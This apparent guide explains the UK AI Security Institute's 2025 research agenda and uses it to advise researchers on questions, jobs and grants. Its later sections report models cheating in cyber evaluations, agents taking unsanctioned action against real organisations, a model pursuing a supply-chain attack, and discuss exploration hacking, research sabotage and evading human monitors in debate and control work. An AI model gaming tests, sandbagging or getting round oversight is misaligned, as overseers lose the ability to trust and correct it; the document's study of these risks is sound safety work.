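# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda as a guide to research and career choice

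## What does the agenda say, and what kind of document is it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, often before companies release them, and reports its findings to ministers and the companies. It also looks for ways to make these systems safer. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the government announced its present name and a stronger focus on security risks in February 2025. AISI published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. It sets out the risks AISI studies, the remedies it works on and some of the questions it plans to study next.

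The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In June 2026 its website listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July, abolished DSIT in his first week, as Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office's September announcement of a new AISI vice-chair, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), is consistent with the move.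 On 30 November, the footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT.

### The eleven research areas

The agenda has two halves, one on risks and one on solutions. The first covers six domains in which AI could do serious harm, and two areas on measuring AI systems well. The second covers three kinds of solution. The table gives a shortened version of AISI's problem statement for each area and one question from its plans. Where AISI wrote a task, the table rewords it as a question.

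| Area | The problem, as AISI states it | A question for future work |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk domains** | | |
| Cyber misuse | AI systems are getting better at tasks on computer systems, and malicious users could sharply increase the rate and sophistication of cyberattacks. | How much better do unskilled people perform cyber tasks with an AI model than with the internet alone? |
| Dual-use science | Systems that are highly capable at science bring benefits and also risks of misuse. | AISI published none. |
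| Criminal misuse | Frontier AI may help criminals more than the internet does, but it is uncertain which crimes will grow and what would counter them. | How far can models that generate audio, images or video assist crimes such as impersonation scams? |
| Autonomous systems | Models may become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own, so people must control them, align them, or both. | How inclined are models to preserve themselves or to undermine controls? |
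| Societal resilience | AI is spreading through society, and it is unclear how critical sectors use it or how well the UK would cope with large-scale adoption. | How do risks such as overreliance on AI, or unstable markets full of interacting AI agents, develop? |
| Human influence | As people delegate decisions to AI systems, those systems may gain the capacity to manipulate or subtly steer them. | Does AI advice on health, relationships or careers improve people's wellbeing or harm it? |
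| **Measurement** | | |
| Science of evaluations | The testing of AI is a young field with immature tools, little agreement on methods and haphazard statistics. | Can researchers predict a new model's capabilities before they test it? |
| Capabilities post-training | Models often do not show their full abilities without special techniques, so observers may underestimate them. | What is the true ceiling of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify? |
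| **Solutions** | | |
| Safeguards | Adversaries will increasingly target AI systems, either to misuse them or to disrupt them. | Are there feasible ways to prevent the misuse of open-weight models? |
| Control | Current alignment methods cannot guarantee that an AI system's goals match human intentions, and developers use only minimal controls. | How effective are human reviewers at checking what AI systems do? |
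| Alignment | No known method reliably prevents sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. | Does debate between AI systems measurably improve their performance? |

Much of the work on risks consists of evaluations, structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. By May 2025 the cyber team had built more than 80 automated evaluations. These run quickly, but AISI found that they often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities. Specialists in cybersecurity and AI therefore also probe models by hand, as a skilled attacker would.

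The criminal misuse team wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. The team reworded these requests to make a large set, gave the set to several models and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that the test covered only text, single exchanges and a model's willingness to comply. A high share of substantial answers therefore points to weak refusal training, but doesn't show whether a criminal would gain anything that a search engine could not provide. The planned follow-up studies test this by comparing AI models' output on longer tasks with the work of people who have only internet search.

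In the autonomous systems domain, AISI tests whether models could evade human oversight and whether they are inclined to try. The human influence team works mostly through laboratory studies with volunteers. It also surveys the public. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human and should not express emotions. Societal resilience was a new activity in 2025, so its section is thin. AISI planned to begin by collecting data, interviews and field observations on how organisations use AI.

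The two measurement areas exist because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The post-training team therefore tries to get the best possible performance from a model through better prompts, extra software tools and further training. The science of evaluations team works on the statistics. Long, complex tests are expensive, so results are scarce, and the team was exploring a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses patterns across many tasks and models to improve the estimates drawn from sparse results.

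### Safeguards, control and alignment

The three solution areas differ in where the danger comes from. Safeguards are technical measures that stop people from misusing or hijacking an AI system. AISI studies them largely by attacking them. Its AgentHarm benchmark, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, showed that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, even when the tester didn't try to trick them.

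Alignment and control both address danger from the AI system itself. Alignment means making AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions. Control means measures meant to keep a system safe even if it is not aligned, such as having a second AI system monitor it and limiting what it can access.

The safety case connects these areas. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. AISI drafts incomplete versions, called safety case sketches, to show which evidence is missing, and takes research questions from the gaps. One sketch outlines how a company could show that an AI agent working inside it would not leak sensitive data. The argument holds only if three claims are true: the testers brought out the agent's real ability to leak data, the protections work at least as well in use as they did in testing, and the developers estimated the remaining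 risk conservatively.

The alignment section contains the most theory. AISI starts with honesty because a deceptive system could hide information relevant to its safety, while researchers could use an honest one to help with the rest of the problem. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are mathematical proofs that a given claim about the system must be true once training, or a similar process, has converged (settled into a stable result). Because these proofs assume convergence, the team also needs reasons to believe that training does converge, and experiments to check that the theory fits real models.

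One process under study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods of correctly rewarding AI behaviour that is too complex for people to judge efficiently. It has a known flaw called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can construct a misleading argument in polynomial time, which stays manageable as problems get larger, but an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute it, which quickly becomes impossible. AISI wrote that it was optimistic about a solution, but that the solution might require strict assumptions. It also acknowledged that honesty would not be enough, because an honest AI researcher can still be wrong.

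### How AISI chooses areas and expects to have an effect

The AI Security Institute's agenda names three factors behind the choice of areas:

- the risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security;
- the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse;
- a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solution.

The second factor narrows the field considerably. With crimes such as fraud, AISI is interested in where frontier models help criminals significantly more than the internet or the dark web already does. The third factor is reflected in AISI's partners, which include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the national security agencies. Few of them would share their files with a university group. AISI presents the three factors as examples of what it considers, but does not weight them or score the eleven areas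 against them, so outsiders cannot work out why one area made the list and another did not.

AISI also describes three ways its research is supposed to have an effect. The first, which it calls state awareness, is to inform decision-makers in the British government, the US government and national security bodies, as well as other governments. There is good evidence that this happens. The AI minister's statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), relied on AISI's tests, which showed that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that recent models were well above that trend.

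The second route is to turn findings into international standards and protocols. The evidence for this route is more indirect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. A country can do this without adopting the UK institute's protocols.

The third is to act as an independent technical partner to AI companies, testing their models and telling them about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way before models were released. They also point out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model, and they describe its access as under threat. Losing access would also damage the first route, because much of what AISI can tell ministers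 comes from those tests.

### What the document leaves out

AISI acknowledges several limits. It calls the agenda a snapshot of its priorities. It says each list of future questions is a sample, which it may expand after talking to experts and in line with government priorities. It gives no details of its work on dual-use science. It also says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, a policy that some people criticise.

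The gap in dual-use science is large. In its introduction, AISI puts chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studies, and most of that work would seem to belong in this domain. A biologist who wants to know what AISI is working on will learn almost nothing from the agenda. More generally, if a question is missing from the lists, that is weak evidence that AISI is uninterested in it or that nobody there is already working on it.

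AISI says the agenda is meant to draw attention to priority risks and solutions, encourage other research bodies and funders to work on them, and invite possible collaborators to get in touch. It is not a call for funding proposals or a work plan, and AISI does not rank the questions or attach budgets or deadlines to them. AISI also promises hiring priorities in the introduction, but the only direct guidance on jobs is a link to current vacancies at the end.

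### Has AISI replaced it?

There is no sign that AISI had replaced or revised the agenda by the end of November 2026. In June AISI's website still described it as the institute's "most recent research agenda", and a page AISI published on 30 November linked to it. Parts of the text are now dated, such as its description of societal resilience as new for 2025 and its promise of further details "shortly" about a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves across the internet.

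Two later publications from the AI Security Institute (AISI) could be mistaken for successors to the agenda. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents test results and does not set new priorities. It reports, for example, that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also published a list of questions for the Alignment Project, an international research fund it launched in July 2025. The list is sorted by academic discipline, running roughly from theory to experiment. It is more detailed than the agenda's alignment section but covers only alignment.

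AISI's emphasis has nevertheless shifted. The agenda discusses AI systems that do AI research mainly as systems that could help with alignment work or sabotage it. By June 2026, AISI listed the ability of AI systems to conduct their own AI research first among its examples of what it studies under autonomy. In November, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the subject in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

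Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it is highly uncertain how far the process will go, but it might extend to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded that if development continues as it is going now, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's "ability to oversee and control them", though they called this conclusion highly uncertain. The Straits Times report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also attributes to the letter the remark that recursive self-improvement "has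 come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript this is Burnham's own comment between the two quotations.

In another passage quoted by The Straits Times, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is close to AISI's May 2025 problem statement for alignment, so the older document still describes AISI's position on this point.

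## How can a researcher or job applicant use it to choose a question or a role?

The AI Security Institute plans to answer most of the questions in the agenda itself. A researcher who picks one at random may end up competing with a large team that has access to unreleased models. That team also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, according to the Institute's *About* page.

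Outsiders can avoid this by studying a part of the question that AISI cannot or will not cover, by repeating AISI's work to see whether the result holds, or by joining AISI. Replication is useful because AISI keeps some of its methods secret, and models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Alignment is an exception, because AISI wants outsiders to do much of that work.

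### Choosing a question

AISI doesn't tell outsiders how to pick from its lists. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Pick an area in which you already have skills, data or contacts.
2. Find a decision that the answer could change, and identify who would make it.
3. Check whether the work needs access that only AISI has.
4. Check whether anyone has already answered the question.
5. Decide whether to work independently, propose a collaboration or apply for a job.

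For example, one question in the control section is how well human reviewers can check what AI agents do. The AI Security Institute notes that earlier studies used language models in place of human auditors, and says it would be excited to see research on real ones. It suggests studying the reviewers' skills, the time they spend on each record of an agent's work, and their tools.

How much sabotage human reviewers miss matters to a decision about international AI standards. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for international agreement on four guardrails for AI. One is that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If human reviewers miss most sabotage, a standard that relies on them will not achieve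 much.

A university could run the study without secret access by recruiting programmers as reviewers and using ControlArena, a set of simulated company codebases that AISI has released for control experiments. AISI does not seem to have answered the question already. By 26 October its blog had reported several tests of automated monitors, including those inside AI companies, but no study of human reviewers. That is only weak evidence of a gap, so a researcher should also search the literature and write to the control team before starting.

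Outsiders can't do some other projects because they lack the necessary access. In June 2026, in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, AISI advertised for staff to join its Model Transparency team, which studies whether people can still trust tests and monitoring as AI systems become harder to read. One project was to compare how easily overseers can monitor the written reasoning of different frontier models, using reasoning records that several companies share with AISI. The advertisement also described experiments that anyone with enough computing power could run, because they use open-weight models.

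The access test largely determines the last step, which is choosing between independent work, collaboration and a job at AISI. Independent work is simplest if public models and tools are enough. Collaboration makes sense for someone who has a scarce skill or dataset but needs AISI's access for part of the project. A job is better if the whole project depends on unreleased models or government information.

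### How the Alignment Team breaks up its problem

The day after the agenda came out, AISI published a longer post on its alignment work, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. The team starts from a coordination problem. The most useful piece of alignment research often depends on what other people are doing, but researchers find these connections hard to see, so they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that matter more.

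The team writes a safety case sketch for a proposed alignment method and restates each gap in the evidence as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. It then looks for specialists who do not yet work on alignment and funds them to solve these problems.

One such problem is "eliciting bad contexts", or finding the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can work on this without decoding a whole network. Theorists can assume that someone will solve it and work on the rest of the safety case themselves.

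The team wanted to hear from complexity theorists, game theorists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers, as well as people who could build datasets or run experiments with volunteers. It thought there were already enough problems for about ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

In long-established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers instead tend to write one after development, to justify a system that a company is about to deploy. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to rely on the document, but it matters less for finding research questions. Even so, a sketch that ignores hazards from earlier in development will miss the questions they raise. Safety engineers could contribute here, but the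 team's list of specialists does not mention them.

### A theoretical example: AI debate

The AI systems in a debate keep the human judge's task small by breaking the disputed claim into subclaims and pursuing only one of them. They repeat this until they reach something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system defends the change, and the other objects to one function, then to one step within it, and finally to the version of a software library, which the judge can look up.

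The obfuscated arguments problem breaks this method. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater cannot point to the flaw and doesn't win.

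Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a company would need. They imagined a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. To show that this is safe, it must defend four claims:

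- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
- An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small during use, because the company keeps training the agent.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few bad actions.

The final claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. The claim about training has its own gap, because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The argument also assumes that human judges are mostly right about the small questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques.

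They hoped a new form of debate would deal with obfuscation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it the following month. One AI system, the prover, still breaks the problem into subclaims. The other, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low.

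Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Any subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth and the prover no longer gains much from obfuscation.

With this method, an estimator can defeat an honest prover's correct argument by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the overall conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic must discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4.

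Under the main theorem, if the debate has *d* levels, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. A prover that gives the right answer with probability *p* can expect at most *p*/ρ^(d+1) + η against a good estimator, where η is a small margin of error. Lying therefore lowers the prover's payoff. The upper limit holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

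The theorem leaves practical difficulties. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor *q*·2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and nearly 11 billion for ten. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to be useful. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that payoff is only 1/4,096.

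The theorem's history is also a good argument for outside checking. An earlier version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors, based at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated 23 July 2026. Anyone building on the result should use that version.

The agenda's question about obfuscated arguments therefore has a partial answer, and several narrower questions remain for different specialists:

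- A complexity theorist could look for ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones.
- A machine learning researcher could train models to practise exploration hacking and test ways to detect it. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.
- A cognitive scientist could study where human judges make systematic errors and how to design the judging process around them.

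A more basic experimental question is whether debate helps at all. Buhl and colleagues report that it has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked. So far, that improvement has not extended to debates where they had little or no such advantage.

A commenter on the Alignment Team's post did not expect debate to work, but thought solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. That seems right for exploration hacking and human error, which would affect other training methods too. Theorems about one debate protocol would be less useful elsewhere, so they are a poor choice for a researcher who doubts debate.

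### An empirical example: human influence

The agenda's human influence section suits researchers who run studies with volunteers. Its example is a chat game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender, and that player is instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. A person or a chatbot can take either role, so the game can measure both how well AI deceives people and how well it spots deception.

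AISI has since done much work in this area. Its large study of what makes conversational AI persuasive appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. AISI also lists a large study of people who use AI to find political information, a paper showing that the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user, and a test in five languages of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked.

Anyone planning another persuasion experiment should start with the *Science* study and check which media its AI systems used. The agenda's question is about multimodal systems, which can use images, sound or video as well as text, and results from text conversations may not apply to a synthetic voice.

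Two of the agenda's other questions look more open, because none of the studies on AISI's blog up to October 2026 appears to address either directly. One is whether long-term contact with AI systems that seek a relationship can change people's preferences. The other is whether personal advice from AI leaves people better or worse off. A university team could study the second question by randomly assigning volunteers to take personal advice from a chatbot or from their usual sources, then measuring their wellbeing months later. The work needs time and ethical approval, but no unreleased models. AI companies could use the results to decide how their chatbots should handle personal advice.

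### Questions that events have overtaken

In May 2025 AISI planned to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must carry out a sequence of attack steps. By March 2026 it had tested seven language models on two of them. By early May, two models had each completed a simulated attack from start to finish. Another basic range would therefore add little. A better research question is how to get scores that people can trust, since models cheat in these tests and get further when evaluators give them more computing power.

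AISI also planned to study how inclined models are to undermine controls. It disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In October it examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Since frontier models have already acted this way, researchers still need to find out why it happens and which kinds of training or oversight reduce it.

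### Using it to find a job

The agenda is a better guide to the subjects the AI Security Institute (AISI) works on than to its current teams. On 12 October 2026, AISI's recruitment site had eight listings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. None of the eight named criminal misuse, societal resilience, science of evaluations or capabilities post-training. The table matches some of the agenda's areas to listings from 2026.

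| Area in the agenda | Related listing in 2026 | Useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse and autonomous systems | Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team: expressions of interest in October | Cybersecurity, building tests for AI agents |
| Dual-use science | Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio: listed in October | Software engineering |
| Human influence | Engineering Lead: listed in October | Software engineering, studies with volunteers |
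| Safeguards | Misuse Red Team: closed on 30 September | Language model research, attacks on AI systems |
| Alignment | Workstream Lead, Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations: listed in October | Research, AI governance, policy writing |

By 23 November, AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, had only one job left, for a workplace technology engineer, next to a notice that there were no open roles. The November Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to AISI, so the money is not yet a reason to expect more vacancies.

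People who want to work on debate should ask whether the alignment team still works on it. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the method and is an author of both debate papers, is no longer AISI's chief scientist. The October vacancy under alignment was for risk modelling, and the role described in the listing *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* involves policy writing as well as research.

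AISI distinguishes between research scientists, who choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who build the systems the experiments need. In its advertisement for the safeguards role, *Misuse Red Team*, AISI listed hands-on research with language models, publications at leading machine learning venues and clean research code as examples of what it wanted. It did not expect one person to have everything. For the Model Transparency role, it also required applicants to be able to direct AI agents and check their work.

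Both advertisements gave the same pay terms. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. AISI expected to hire for Model Transparency at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly level 5 for exceptional candidates. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension. At level 4 the base was £47,355 in September, so the contribution comes to about £13,700 a year.

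The AI Security Institute sets out these further conditions:

- **Location:** The main office is in central London. Some staff can use government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford. The Model Transparency role required three days a week in person.
- **Nationality:** AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.
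- **Selection:** Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including one with senior leaders. Applicants for other roles have a similar number of interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task.

Security clearance can be a greater obstacle than nationality. Everyone the Misuse Red Team hires must pass a criminal record check and basic personnel screening, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, the highest level AISI mentions, usually requires at least ten. Someone who has never lived in the UK can therefore be at a disadvantage for some posts, even though they can get a visa through AISI.

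AISI uses the agenda in recruitment. Its *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling and investigating future AI agents invites researchers whose ideas do not fit any workstream in its "current research agenda". Applicants can therefore expect AISI to recognise a project described in the agenda's terms, and they can still express interest if theirs falls outside it. The invitation does not show that matching an application to the agenda improves the chances of getting a job.

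## What has AISI paid outsiders to study, and how hard is it to win a grant?

AISI has run three grant programmes for outside researchers. It announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants a year before the agenda, the Challenge Fund two months before and the Alignment Project almost three months after. None appears to have been open to new applications in early December 2026.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
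|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Total | Up to £8.5 million announced | £5 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could apply | UK-based organisations, with partners abroad | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
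| Subjects | Risks to infrastructure, public services and workplaces that adopt AI | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Alignment and control |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 in the first three months | More than 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Number unclear | 60 |
| Status | Closed; 12-month projects | Closed on 1 August 2025 | Closed; a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 |

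### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The first programme focused mostly on institutions that adopt AI, such as hospitals, courts and councils. The government announced it at the AI Seoul Summit with up to £8.5 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes it as a fund for UK-based organisations working with international partners.

AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all 20 grant winners. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI failures. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre was funded to study AI in high-hazard industries. The Alan Turing Institute's grant was for studying AI-generated disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. Teams at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's College London were funded to study how AI agents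 compete and cooperate.

Most of this work falls under what the agenda later called societal resilience. The work on interacting agents fits especially well, because the agenda includes questions about markets full of them. A few projects fit better elsewhere, such as an Oxford team's work on the safety of AI agents that operate a computer, which is closer to safeguards.

Twenty grants of up to £200,000 each cost at most £4 million, less than half of what the government had announced. The government had said that the most promising proposals could receive more money later, and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, published by AISI, calls the programme "Systemic Safety Phase 1". AISI's grants page listed no second phase in mid-2025.

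### The Challenge Fund

When the UK government launched the Challenge Fund in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it spoke of protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping people in control of AI. Three months later, after publishing its research agenda, AISI revised the fund's priority areas to bring them closer to the agenda. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

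That covers four of the agenda's eleven areas. All three kinds of solution had a grant line, but only one of the six risk domains and neither of the measurement areas did. A criminologist who wanted to study AI fraud, or a statistician with ideas about evaluations, had to rely on AISI's general invitation to propose other topics.

AISI's reason appears to be that it had already built up its own testing. In AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it wrote that AI's abilities were quickly outgrowing the measures against misuse and loss of control, and that it would now expand its work on those measures, partly by funding others. It gave examples of what it wanted:

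- For safeguards, it wanted defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.
- For control, it wanted test environments that resemble the code and infrastructure inside AI companies.
- For alignment, it wanted to know which parts of alignment research AI systems could do themselves, and where automation would fail.

Outsiders can't work out the fund's success rate without the final number of applications or awards. The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, but neither the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), last edited that October, nor AISI's posts about the fund list any winners. If AISI spent the full £5 million, the limits on grant size imply between 25 and 100 awards. AISI had received more than a hundred applications by June, with almost two months to go.

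### What the Alignment Project asked for

A proposal to the Alignment Project had to contribute to either control or alignment. AISI sorted the fund's list of questions by academic field so that newcomers to AI safety could find their own subject quickly. The fields named in Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* include cryptography, economics, probability and cognitive science. Three examples show the kind of question a specialist would find:

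- **Computational complexity theory** is the study of how much computation a problem needs. Many proposals for safe training have people or weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. In AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the question is when such arrangements have good equilibria, meaning stable outcomes in which the stronger system gains nothing by misbehaving.
- **Learning theory** deals with what a system picks up from its training. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere, for instance because the reward measured the wrong thing or an attacker found the worst possible prompt. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how the training process shapes behaviour in new situations.
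- **Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. Training may keep a model's errors rare, but rare errors could still cluster where they do most harm. AISI had asked in its earlier post on mitigations how researchers could rule that out.

The list is lopsided, and AISI explained why. In its introduction on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Many of the alignment questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight because AISI's staff and collaborators had worked on those. The project asked readers not to take the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, and it accepted proposals on questions not on the list.

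The fund's choice of advisers also hints at what it values. On the AI Security Institute's website, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln praise the search for provable guarantees. But the board also includes Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation, Redwood Research, is known for its work on AI control, and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar.

### How an application works

Applicants to the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project went through much the same stages. They first submitted an expression of interest, a short proposal that AISI used to choose a shortlist. Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor to turn its idea into a full application with a detailed budget.

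AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant papers or other outputs by their team. AISI judged these short proposals on five criteria:

1. The research is relevant to the fund's goals and addresses a well-defined problem.
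2. The plan is feasible within the proposed time and budget.
3. The idea is original and goes beyond a small improvement to existing work.
4. The results will be usable, and the applicants explain how they will reach the people who need them.
5. The team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

The agenda can help most with the fourth criterion, a theory of impact, which sets out the steps by which the research is supposed to change something. An applicant who has already identified a decision that the findings could affect, and the person or body that would make it, has much of this part written.

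The sponsor's help lasted four weeks, after which a panel with no sponsors on it assessed the full application. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, so a project might succeed because it suited one particular funder. Four Canadian projects instead received their money through a national programme, at up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

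The Challenge Fund was designed to be quicker. AISI's *Grants* lists stages that add up to eight to ten weeks, including about two weeks for work with the sponsor. AISI looked for research that would not happen without its money and invited people to reapply.

Applicants to the Alignment Project had six weeks to submit, and AISI planned to give them the first results a week after the deadline. It planned to make final decisions by 19 November 2025 but did not announce the grants until three months after that date.

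AISI pays for each month's work afterwards, once the team has reported on its milestones. A small non-profit without savings may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime. AISI can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases. Under the Challenge Fund's first terms, winners would have waited until the end of the project to be paid, but AISI changed this after applicants complained.

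AISI's eligibility form also requires people to apply through a university, a registered non-profit or a company. AISI mentions independent researchers when it explains how it sets the size of a grant, but someone without an employer would have to find a host organisation or set one up.

### The odds

AISI published enough figures to work out the success rates for two of the programmes. The application counts are minimums, so percentages calculated from them are upper limits.

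| Stage | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who reached the shortlist | 82 of 300+ (27%) | 101 of 800+ (13%) |
| Shortlisted applicants who won a grant | 20 of 82 (24%) | 60 of 101 (59%) |
| All applicants who won a grant | 20 of 300+ (7%) | 60 of 800+ (7.5%) |

The two programmes had almost the same overall success rate, but the difficult stage came at a different point in each. For the systemic grants, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up a shortlist and an expert panel assessed it. AISI then made the final choice, rejecting about three quarters of the shortlisted applicants. The Alignment Project rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage, based on some 1,200 words and a list of past work. Those who got through had a better than even chance of winning a grant.

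This is a good reason to spend most of the effort on the expression of interest. If AISI kept to its timetable, it reviewed more than a hundred a day, which left little time to puzzle out an unclear one. A first attempt also takes fairly little work, because only shortlisted teams had to write a full proposal.

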